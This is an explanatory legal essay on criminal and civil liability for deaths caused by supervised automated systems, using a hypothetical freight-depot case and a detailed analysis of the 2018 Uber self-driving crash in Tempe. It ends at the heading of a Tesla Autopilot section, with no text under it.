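# Who bears legal responsibility when an AI system with a human supervisor causes death

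## The people in the chain and what the law must prove

When an automated system kills someone while a person is supposed to be supervising it, legal responsibility can fall on the company that built the system, the company that deployed it, the supervisor, more than one of them, or nobody. These systems range from aircraft autopilots to cars that steer by machine learning. Courts have mostly judged such deaths under laws that predate the systems: homicide law, the rules on when a company has committed a crime, and compensation law.

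An invented case shows how the rules apply together. A developer sells software that drives yard trucks, which move trailers around a freight depot. A logistics company, the deployer, runs six of these trucks at night. One employee on an hourly wage, the human monitor, watches the trucks on six screens and can stop any of them with a button. One night, the software in one truck fails to recognise a mechanic crouching behind a trailer as a person. The truck reverses and kills the mechanic while the monitor is looking at a different screen.

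No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), so the software can owe no duties and bear no liability. *AI and the Law* (Burgoyne, Workman and Ahuja, 2025), a discussion paper for the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concludes that a human being or a company has to answer for the system. Sometimes there may be none who can, which the paper calls a liability gap. It adds that a gap isn't automatically a defect, since plenty of harm done by people also ends with nobody liable. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) describes an academic proposal to hold the program itself criminally liable, at least for offences that need no guilty mind, such as speeding, but points out that it is unclear who or what would then be punished.

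Real chains are often longer than the one at the depot. Burgoyne and colleagues list preparing data, training a model, fine-tuning it, building the surrounding software, testing and selling as separate steps, and a different company in a different country may carry out each one. Sometimes the developer and the deployer are the same firm. The three roles are still worth separating because each offers a different way to prevent the death. The developer could have fixed the software, the deployer could have paid for a second monitor, and the monitor could have pressed the button.

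### Acts, omissions and duties

To convict someone of homicide, prosecutors must prove conduct, a mental state and causation. No person at the depot ran the mechanic over. The humans' wrongdoing was mostly failure to act, which is a crime only where the person had a legal duty to act. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have copied in part, sets out this rule. English law has the same rule, according to *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for its own lawyers. The monitor might have committed homicide by failing to stop the reversing truck, because stopping trucks is the monitor's job, but a visiting delivery driver who saw the truck and walked on would not have.

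The monitor's position resembles that of a railway gatekeeper whom an English court convicted of manslaughter in 1902. He had gone to lunch and left a level-crossing gate open, and a train hit a cart on the line. His duty came from his contract of employment. People further up the chain can also owe a duty. Under English case law, a person who helps to create a danger, and who knows or ought to know that it has become life-threatening, must normally take reasonable steps to save the people it threatens. That rule could cover an engineer at the developer who learns of the fault after the sale and keeps quiet.

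The *Model Penal Code* adds that the defendant must have been physically capable of performing the omitted act. If the mechanic was visible on the screen for four tenths of a second, no monitor could have reacted, whatever the job description required. Porter and colleagues include whether a role is achievable among their tests of whether it has been fairly assigned. Their example of a role that fails this test is the human who must take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

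### The guilty mind

Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires mens rea. The *Model Penal Code* arranges the possibilities as a ladder of four.

| Mental state | What prosecutors must prove about the death | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Causing it was the defendant's conscious aim | The monitor hates the mechanic and leaves the button alone so that the truck will kill |
| Knowledge | The defendant was aware that it was practically certain | The night manager knows that one truck's sensors are dead and that a crew is lying across its lane, and sends it anyway to keep to the schedule |
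| Recklessness | The defendant was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and ran it | The developer's head of testing reads that the software misses one crouching person in forty, and releases it without a warning |
| Criminal negligence | The defendant should have been aware of such a risk, and was not | The monitor spends half the shift watching a film on a phone and never thinks about the mechanics |

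The two lowest levels of fault differ in whether the person was aware of the risk. Both require a gross departure from proper conduct, so ordinary carelessness is not enough for either. The monitor in the original story, who was looking at the wrong one of six screens, has probably committed no crime.

The defendant's mental state usually determines which homicide crime applies. Under the Code's homicide provisions, reprinted by Open Casebook, a purposeful or knowing killing is murder. A reckless killing is typically manslaughter and a negligent one negligent homicide, as Antill explains in the *Yale Law Journal*. Extreme recklessness can make a killing murder. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on crime and generative AI, illustrates this with the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building.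 The dogs had been involved in about thirty earlier incidents, Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court later held that the charge required her to have been aware that her conduct endangered another person's life.

The same guide compares Knoller's case with Ford's. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew about the flaw and chose to save money. The jury acquitted the company. Just Security concludes that the liability of technology makers may depend on how predictable the specific harm was and how they responded to warnings. That seems right but incomplete. Knoller both received the warnings and held the leash, so hers was the only state of mind to examine,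 whereas a manufacturer's warnings reach people in different offices.

English law draws the lines differently. Murder requires an intent to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, according to the CPS's *Homicide* guidance, and the offence that matters most for careless deaths is gross negligence manslaughter. Prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant owed the victim a duty of care;
- the defendant negligently breached it;
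- the breach foreseeably gave rise to a serious and obvious risk of death;
- the breach caused the death; and
- the breach was bad enough to deserve criminal punishment.

Most cases that fail do so on the last element, which requires the breach to be gross. Judges tell juries that even very serious mistakes are not enough, and that the conduct must be "truly exceptionally bad". Prosecutors need not show that the defendant saw the risk, since the test is what a reasonably prudent person in that role would have foreseen. Poor training does not excuse a breach, but a jury may weigh it in deciding whether the breach was gross. A monitor in the first week of the job, with two hours of instruction, could therefore use those facts only to argue that the breach was not gross.

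In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who had failed to properly examine the eyes of a boy who later died. The court held that a jury must judge the risk by what was knowable at the moment of the breach, not by what the defendant would have discovered by doing the job properly. Otherwise, it reasoned, health workers would commit manslaughter whenever they skipped a routine test that would have revealed a fatal condition. Applied to software, the rule has the awkward result that an engineer who never tested the trucks on crouching people has a defence, while one who ran the test and saw the failures does not. But the court left room to convict for an omission made despite clear warnings, so an engineer who had near-miss reports could not rely on never having run the test.

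### When the next person also fails

The defendant's conduct must also have caused the death. The usual starting point is to ask whether the victim would have died anyway. The mechanic would have lived without the software error, and probably also without the monitor's lapse. Prosecutors don't have to choose between the two. In English law a breach need only have contributed significantly to the death, and the CPS guidance states that it is not the jury's role to pick the dominant cause.

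Causation is harder to prove for omissions, because the prosecution must show that the missing act would have saved the victim. In *R v Misra*, a case about two doctors, the trial judge told jurors to acquit unless they were sure that the patient would have survived with proper treatment. Similarly, if the truck needs four metres to stop and the mechanic was three metres behind it when first visible, the monitor's inattention did not cause the death, even if the control-room video shows that the monitor was not watching.

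Everyone further up the chain can argue instead that the monitor should have caught the problem. This argument treats the monitor's failure as an intervening act, a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. In *R v Pagett* (1983), the Court of Appeal accepted that a third person's intervention can count as the sole cause of a death and so relieve the first wrongdoer, but it upheld Pagett's manslaughter conviction. He had fired at police officers while holding a girl in front of him as a shield, and the officers fired back and killed her.

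Later cases depend largely on whether the intervening conduct was a free and informed choice and whether it was foreseeable. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), which the CPS guidance summarises, the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a drug was not guilty of manslaughter when the buyer, knowing the facts, injected it and died. In *R v A* (2020), a lorry driver fell asleep, left the carriageway and hit the defendant's parked car, killing a passenger. The trial judge stopped the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling because another vehicle might foreseeably run off the road into the car, and the jury did not need to be sure that anyone could have predicted exactly how it happened. Canada's Supreme Court treats both factors as aids to judgment. TheCourt.ca's *R v Maybin* describes its 2012 ruling that neither is decisive, and that the question remains whether the first person's act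 was still a significant contributing cause.

Of these cases, the sleeping lorry driver is the closest to the depot. A monitor who sees the mechanic and, out of spite, lets the truck go probably breaks the chain of causation, but one whose attention has drifted after four uneventful months probably does not, because attention drifts in that job. Burgoyne and colleagues describe automation complacency, in which operators have less to do as a system improves, start to assume that the system is infallible, and watch it less closely. A deployer that relies on a monitor can expect this, and a lapse it could expect is unlikely to count as an intervening act. On these authorities, the companies would usually do better to dispute the mental state than causation.

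A defendant might also argue that the machine's own behaviour was the intervening act. Burgoyne and colleagues test this argument on the case of a household robot that has passed every safety trial and then injures an infant for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The argument is weaker than it looks, at least in a claim for compensation, because the kind of harm must be foreseeable but the mechanism need not be, and a robot moving around near an infant could obviously hurt the child. The makers may still escape liability if they took every reasonable precaution. They have a stronger defence in a manslaughter trial, where the prosecution must show a serious and obvious risk of death.

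### How a company becomes guilty

A company can be a defendant, but it has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the mental states of people who work for it. They have two standard ways of doing this.

Under the rule of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), US federal courts hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee of any rank commits within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved the rule in 1909, in a case about a railway's illegal rebates to sugar shippers. If the night manager recklessly sends a truck with dead sensors down an occupied lane to save time, the manager's recklessness is attributed to the company. The monitor's criminal negligence could in principle also be attributed to the deployer, but a prosecutor would have to show that the monitor was acting at least partly for the company's benefit while watching a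 film. Most US homicide prosecutions take place under state law, however, and some states also require proof, for instance, that the board or a high-ranking manager authorised the crime or recklessly tolerated it.

England traditionally used the much narrower identification doctrine, under which a company was guilty only if someone who counted as its "directing mind and will" was guilty. In 1971 the House of Lords held that the manager of a Tesco supermarket did not qualify. The rule suited prosecutors in cases against tiny firms, where the owner also does the day-to-day work, but let large ones off. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* traces how Parliament has since widened the rule in two steps. Since December 2023 a senior manager's guilt has been enough for economic crimes. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act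 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, extends this to every offence that a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The logistics company's head of operations would surely qualify, but the night manager of one depot among fifty probably would not.

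English law also has a separate offence for deaths, corporate manslaughter, which replaced gross negligence manslaughter for companies in April 2008. The CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter* guidance notes that the offence does not depend on finding a guilty controlling mind. It exists because the two standard doctrines both require that some individual inside the company first committed the whole crime, including both the conduct and the mental state.

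Suppose an engineer at the developer knows that the software misses crouching people, a salesperson there knows that this depot's mechanics crouch in the lanes, and neither has told the other. A doctrine called collective knowledge would treat the company as knowing both facts. The doctrine was an issue in the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric.

Some criminal lawyers are reluctant to extend criminal liability much further. Tatjana Hörnle, in the opening chapter of *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024), part of a book edited by Sabine Gless and Helena Whalen-Bridge, expects a "diffusion of responsibility" in almost every robot accident and thinks society should not punish people merely for building and selling self-learning machines. Hörnle prefers strict licensing and compensation that doesn't require proof of fault, partly because severe standards of care could hold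 back machines that would save lives overall. Thomas Weigend, in the same volume, accepts punishing corporations for what their robots do, but only if the prosecutor can show that people acting for the corporation were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling them.

### Compensation

The mechanic's family can bring a civil claim without waiting for a prosecutor. They need only show that their account is more likely than not to be true, whereas the state, which normally brings criminal cases, must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. The usual civil claim is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, which need not be gross, and a resulting injury.

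In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, published a legal statement on how this works for AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement does not bind any court, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consult it (*AI and liability*, 2026). Its main conclusion is that ordinary negligence law can handle AI. An employer cannot be vicariously liable for a machine, because vicarious liability covers only the wrongs of legal persons, but it is still liable for an employee who misuses one (see also SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). An employer also keeps some duties even when it delegates the work, including the duty to provide a safe system of work. So if the logistics company employed the mechanic, it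 is likely to be liable even if it chose and ran the trucks with care.

Civil courts can also divide financial responsibility for a death, whereas criminal courts cannot divide guilt. A judge may reduce the damages if the mechanic had ignored a warning to stay out of the lane. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that a deployer that has to pay damages can seek a contribution from a developer at fault. If several careless parties together caused a single harm, and no one party's contribution was necessary or sufficient for it, the taskforce sees no reason in principle why a claimant could not succeed by proving that each contributed materially. Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own.

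A product liability claim often requires no proof of carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Burgoyne and colleagues trace the European version to the 1980s and say its purpose is to place the cost on those in the supply chain best able to reduce the danger and insure against it. In the United States, Kingston writes, a defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings, although in 2018 lawyers still disagreed about whether software was a product or a service. The family may still need costly experts to explain why the truck reversed, and the developer may treat the relevant data as a trade secret.

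If the claim succeeds, an insurer will often pay. This is good for the family, but it also means a company can lose a civil case without any individual there suffering much. That is one reason bereaved families keep asking for prosecutions.

### Driver assistance and self-driving

On the road, who is responsible depends heavily on what kind of automation the car has. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but the person in the driving seat remains legally the driver and must watch the road throughout. After a fatal crash, prosecutors can apply the ordinary law of dangerous driving or homicide much as if that person had been steering by hand. A self-driving system does all the driving, at least in certain conditions, without needing supervision. SAE International, an engineering body, grades automation from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At level 3 the car drives itself but a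 person must take over when the system signals, and from level 4 the car must be able to reach safety without help.

A level 2 car and a level 4 car can behave identically for minutes at a time, and the person inside may feel equally unneeded in both. The law requires that person to keep watching only in the level 2 car.

Until its software is ready, a company testing a self-driving car pays a safety driver to sit behind the wheel and step in when needed. The safety driver has a driver's legal duties but does very little driving. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. This outcome is often discussed using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

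## Uber in Tempe, 2018: the safety driver charged and the company cleared

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, sat behind the wheel as the human monitor, alone in the car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had developed the software and ran the test fleet, so Uber was both developer and deployer.

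The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators had the car's sensor data, video from inside the cabin and Uber's records.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of a fixed 11.2-mile route. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, with a speed limit of 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, with the nearest one 380 feet further on. The car's radar first detected her from about 350 feet away. After that, the software relied mainly on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

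| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Will stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Will stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions |
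| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Will stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Too late to steer around; braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Delay ends; alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

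The car slowed slightly towards the end because of a right turn planned at the next junction, not because of Herzberg.

The software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross its path, mainly because of how Uber had designed it. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. It kept reclassifying Herzberg, so it kept treating her as something that had just appeared. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally travel along that lane.

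Uber had also not programmed the software to assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. The software could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Yet Uber's closed-course training for safety drivers included motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and several drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on test runs.

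When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, and only up to about three-quarters of the braking force available on that road. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

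The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated twenty versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in seventeen and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

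### What Vasquez could have seen

Cabin video shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

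The car's forward camera recorded less than a person could see. Herzberg appears out of the dark in its video only about two seconds before the impact, which made the crash look unavoidable. Tempe's police chief said after watching the videos that it would have been difficult to avoid in any mode. In a police test four days later at the same hour, an officer driving the Volvo at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer had the advantage of driving slowly and knowing what to look for. The NTSB took into account a bend in the road, which the car left 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before the impact, and concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

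In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds and said that Vasquez had only 1.8 seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The NTSB gives a similar figure, 1.9 seconds, for how soon after the bend a driver had to brake. The subtraction understates the time available, because a braking car covers much less ground than one that keeps its speed. At the braking rate that police measured, the Volvo would have stopped in about 70 feet, so a driver leaving the bend had roughly two and a half seconds before having to brake. That isn't long at night, but an attentive driver would probably have stopped in time.

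### What Uber had decided beforehand

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. Vasquez began working alone less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

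The second person in the car had also been a check on the driver. Uber still had cameras pointing at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had never been disciplined and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

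The testing division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety.

People inside Uber may have warned the company. Gizmodo, citing an email obtained by the news site The Information, reported that executives had ignored detailed warnings from Uber's safety team. Kratter and Morrison wrote that an Uber whistleblower had told a Tempe detective that the company's safety practices and technology were faulty. No court tested either allegation. Their value to a prosecutor would depend on who received the warnings, when, and whether they concerned the failures that killed Herzberg.

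The NTSB had already issued a more general public warning in 2017, when it listed a driver's inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, involving a car with driver assistance. It also asked manufacturers of such cars to find better ways of detecting when drivers stopped paying attention. Uber dropped the second operator that year.

Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with most of these decisions reversed. Each car carried two people, and a new camera system alerted both the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because engineers had moved Uber's radars to a different frequency and worked out which system's braking commands should take priority. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for jaywalkers.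 In Uber's simulation of the crash, an updated version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. These changes make it hard to argue that the radar conflict had left Uber no choice but to turn off Volvo's braking, although improvements made after a death don't prove that the earlier design was negligent.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

NTSB reports separate the probable cause of a crash from contributing factors. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of this crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone visually distracted her throughout the trip.

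It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its vehicle operators;
- Uber's lack of adequate ways to deal with operators' automation complacency;
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

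The NTSB attributed all three of Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture.

The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Its "probable cause" is also unrelated to the probable cause needed for an indictment, which means enough evidence to justify a charge. Vasquez's lawyers made this point but overstated the NTSB's findings in her favour. They wrote that it had found any inattention to be a direct consequence of Uber's negligence, whereas it had found that Uber's safety culture created conditions that contributed to her distraction.

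In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed complacency to the company as well as the driver. He thought Uber removed the second person partly because the tests were going so well.

### The decision on Uber

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors would normally have handled the case. They passed it to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had previously taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019).

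In a one-page letter dated 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that after a very thorough review she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019), but she gave no reasons. Since Uber was no longer a potential defendant, Maricopa County no longer had a conflict of interest, so Polk sent the case back there for a decision on other charges. She advised the police to get an expert analysis of what the person in the driving seat would or should have seen.

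The NTSB adopted its final report, the fullest public account of Uber's conduct, eight months after prosecutors cleared the company and nine months before they charged Vasquez. When Polk wrote, investigators had already published preliminary findings, including that the software could not brake in an emergency of this kind. But the final report added most of the detail about staffing, supervision and the lack of a safety plan, which matters more to a case against the company than to one against the driver.

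Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said in Wamsley's (2019) *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that the prosecutor's letter declining to charge Uber did not exonerate the company and might reveal little about developers' liability in future cases. Wamsley noted that prosecutors could still charge individual managers or employees. In *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, Phillip Morgan, a legal academic at the University of York, thought such charges were unlikely to succeed and doubted that anyone at Uber except the driver had committed a crime, though he expected the company to face civil liability.

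Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, so no civil court would decide whether the company had been negligent. Kratter and Morrison, who were defending the safety driver, suspected that Uber also wanted to avoid handing over internal documents in a lawsuit. Herzberg's husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe over a brick path on the central reservation, which they said invited people to cross there. The city has since replaced the path with rocks.

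### The case against Vasquez

Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020. She pleaded not guilty, and the court set a trial for February 2021 (Insurance Journal, 2020), but the case never went to trial.

Meanwhile, her lawyers asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone. They argued that prosecutors had left out evidence about Uber, including that its software did not account for jaywalkers, that it had disabled the Volvo's own braking system, and that it had removed the second operator. They also argued that the grand jury had applied the wrong standard of care. Prosecutors had invited the jurors to compare her with the driver of an ordinary car, but her lawyers wanted her compared with a person monitoring an automated car.

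The lawyers' standard seems fairer, since monitoring a car and driving one place different demands on attention. That standard would have helped Vasquez a lot if her mind had merely wandered, but it helps less with phone use, because Uber's rules for operators were stricter than most drivers' habits. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and could dismiss them for using a phone while operating a car.

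What Vasquez was looking at therefore mattered, and the accounts conflict. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show, *The Voice*, throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, low in the centre console, although the phone would have been out of the camera's view there. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on that phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone on her right knee, which had a messaging program used by Uber staff open. Vasquez had told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet, which matches neither version. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Even if her lawyers were right, she was not watching the road, but a jury might have judged someone checking her employer's messages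 less harshly than someone watching television.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. It is a less serious crime than negligent homicide but requires a more culpable mental state.

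Because there was no trial, no court ruled on how responsibility for Herzberg's death should be divided between Vasquez and Uber.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator is the crumple zone, protecting the technology and the company behind it. She argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers and software while people's ideas about responsibility stay the same, so after an accident they still look for the person at the controls.

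Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Vasquez did not decide that the software should ignore jaywalkers, delay braking or disable Volvo's system, and her lawyers said she did not know about these decisions. She also did not decide to work alone. Days after the crash, a Stanford CIS commentary (2018) treated the car and the safety driver together as Uber's testing system. On that view, blaming the driver rather than the system makes little sense, because Uber had chosen her, trained her and relied on her as its last safeguard.

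The prosecution replied that Vasquez did have control over what mattered. She had "one job and one job only", the prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge, which was to keep her eyes on the road. She could have braked at any moment and would probably have had time to. Uber had told her not to use a phone. Her lawyer, Albert Morrison, answered that with no second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

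Brady's claim is wrong about Vasquez's job in general. Uber had given her a second person's work as well, and she sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. But the claim is right about the minutes before the crash, when she didn't need to use the tablet.

The research on automation complacency supports part of each argument. The NTSB reviewed studies of simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and its own investigation of a cruise ship that ran aground. It concluded that people are very poor at watching automated systems for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm told her that the software was disengaging, and she took over within three seconds. She could respond quickly to an alarm, but she failed to notice a hazard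 without one, which the research suggests is the part of the job people do worst.

Studies of fading attention show why someone who is trying to watch the road may stop noticing what is on it, but they don't fully explain what Vasquez did. According to the NTSB, she put a phone in the console about 15 minutes before setting off, before she had time to become bored. The NTSB still called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. People are probably more likely to bring entertainment to a job that has never seemed to need much attention, which explains her choice but doesn't make it an involuntary lapse.

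The case against Vasquez looks stronger if hardly any of Uber's other operators looked at phones, and weaker if most did, since the problem would then lie largely in the job. Uber's count of 18 violators doesn't show how common this was, because supervisors mostly watched video of people who had already been reported. A random sample of the recordings would have given a better estimate.

The criminal case dealt only with Vasquez's fault, even though Uber could have expected operators' attention to fail and had removed several safeguards against it. The evidence from Tempe supports that criticism, but not the broader claim, often drawn from the idea of the moral crumple zone, that the operator did nothing wrong. An employee's carelessness can be both blameworthy and predictable, and the more predictable it is, the weaker the employer's excuse for relying on that employee alone.

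### What a charge against Uber would have had to prove

Arizona does not apply the broad federal rule of respondeat superior to most serious crimes. Under the Arizona Revised Statutes' *Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions* (2010), a company commits an offence if the conduct consists of failing to carry out a specific duty imposed by law, or if its directors or a "high managerial agent" engaged in the conduct, authorised it or "recklessly tolerated" it. An ordinary employee's conduct makes the company guilty only of misdemeanours and petty offences, unless the law defining the offence imposes liability on companies (Counsel Stack, *Arizona § 13-305*). Negligent homicide is a felony, so proving Vasquez guilty would probably not have been enough to convict Uber.

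Arizona prosecutors had nevertheless convicted a company of that crime before. In 2001 two workers died after hydrogen sulphide gas overcame them in an underground sewage tank in Yuma. One worked for the tank's owner, Far West Water & Sewer, and the other for a subcontractor. A jury acquitted Far West of manslaughter but convicted it of negligent homicide for its own employee's death, along with four other felonies. The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the convictions and penalties of $1.77 million in *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc* (Weisberg, 2010). Weisberg also wrote *State v. Weidman*, which upheld the negligent homicide convictions of Far West's president. A foreperson pleaded guilty to endangerment, as Vasquez later would, and the subcontractor pleaded guilty to a safety violation.

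Far West's case involved an employer's established duty to provide a safe workplace. Herzberg was a member of the public, so prosecutors would have needed another duty. The Court of Appeals accepted that a duty can come from a statute, a contract or the common law (law developed by judges in their decisions), and Uber presumably owed other road users reasonable care. It is less clear whether that general duty is specific enough for the statute. Arizona's testing rules gave prosecutors few specific duties to accuse Uber of breaking. When Uber began testing there, an order from the governor required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary. Companies did not have to submit a safety plan or apply for permission.

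A case based on managers' conduct looks more promising. The Far West judgment quotes the statute's definition of a high managerial agent as a company officer, or anyone with comparable authority over company policy. Prosecutors could have tried to show that such a person recklessly tolerated phone use by safety drivers. The 18 known violators help show that managers knew of the risk, but Uber had banned phones and fired half of those it caught, which makes it harder to prove that managers tolerated phone use.

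Prosecutors would probably have found it easier to base the charge on what managers had authorised themselves. The managers had approved testing on city streets at 45 mph with software that made no allowance for jaywalkers, Volvo's automatic braking switched off, and one rarely checked person to catch any mistake. For negligent homicide, the prosecution would not have had to prove that the managers recognised the danger, only that their failure to see it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. Uber could have answered that it had engineering reasons for disabling the braking, that its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and that in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents it had recorded in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. A jury might have found each decision defensible on its own but the combination grossly careless.

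Uber would also have argued that Vasquez's inattention, rather than its own decisions, caused the death. The NTSB's findings on complacency would have weakened that argument, because they suggest Uber should have expected such a lapse. Prosecutors could also have cited Volvo's simulations and Uber's simulation of its updated software as evidence of causation.

Legal scholar Helen Stamp argues in *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024) that Uber was culpable for negligent homicide and that prosecutors should have charged it. She also argues that Vasquez's plea prevented a court from considering the company's part in the death. The public evidence was strong enough to justify a more detailed explanation than Polk's single sentence. Whether Uber would have been convicted is harder to predict, partly because the NTSB described the move to one operator as a company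 decision and did not name whoever approved it. Prosecutors would have had to identify a senior person who authorised the dangerous arrangement or rely on the doctrine of collective knowledge.

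## Tesla Autopilot: drivers prosecuted and the manufacturer sued

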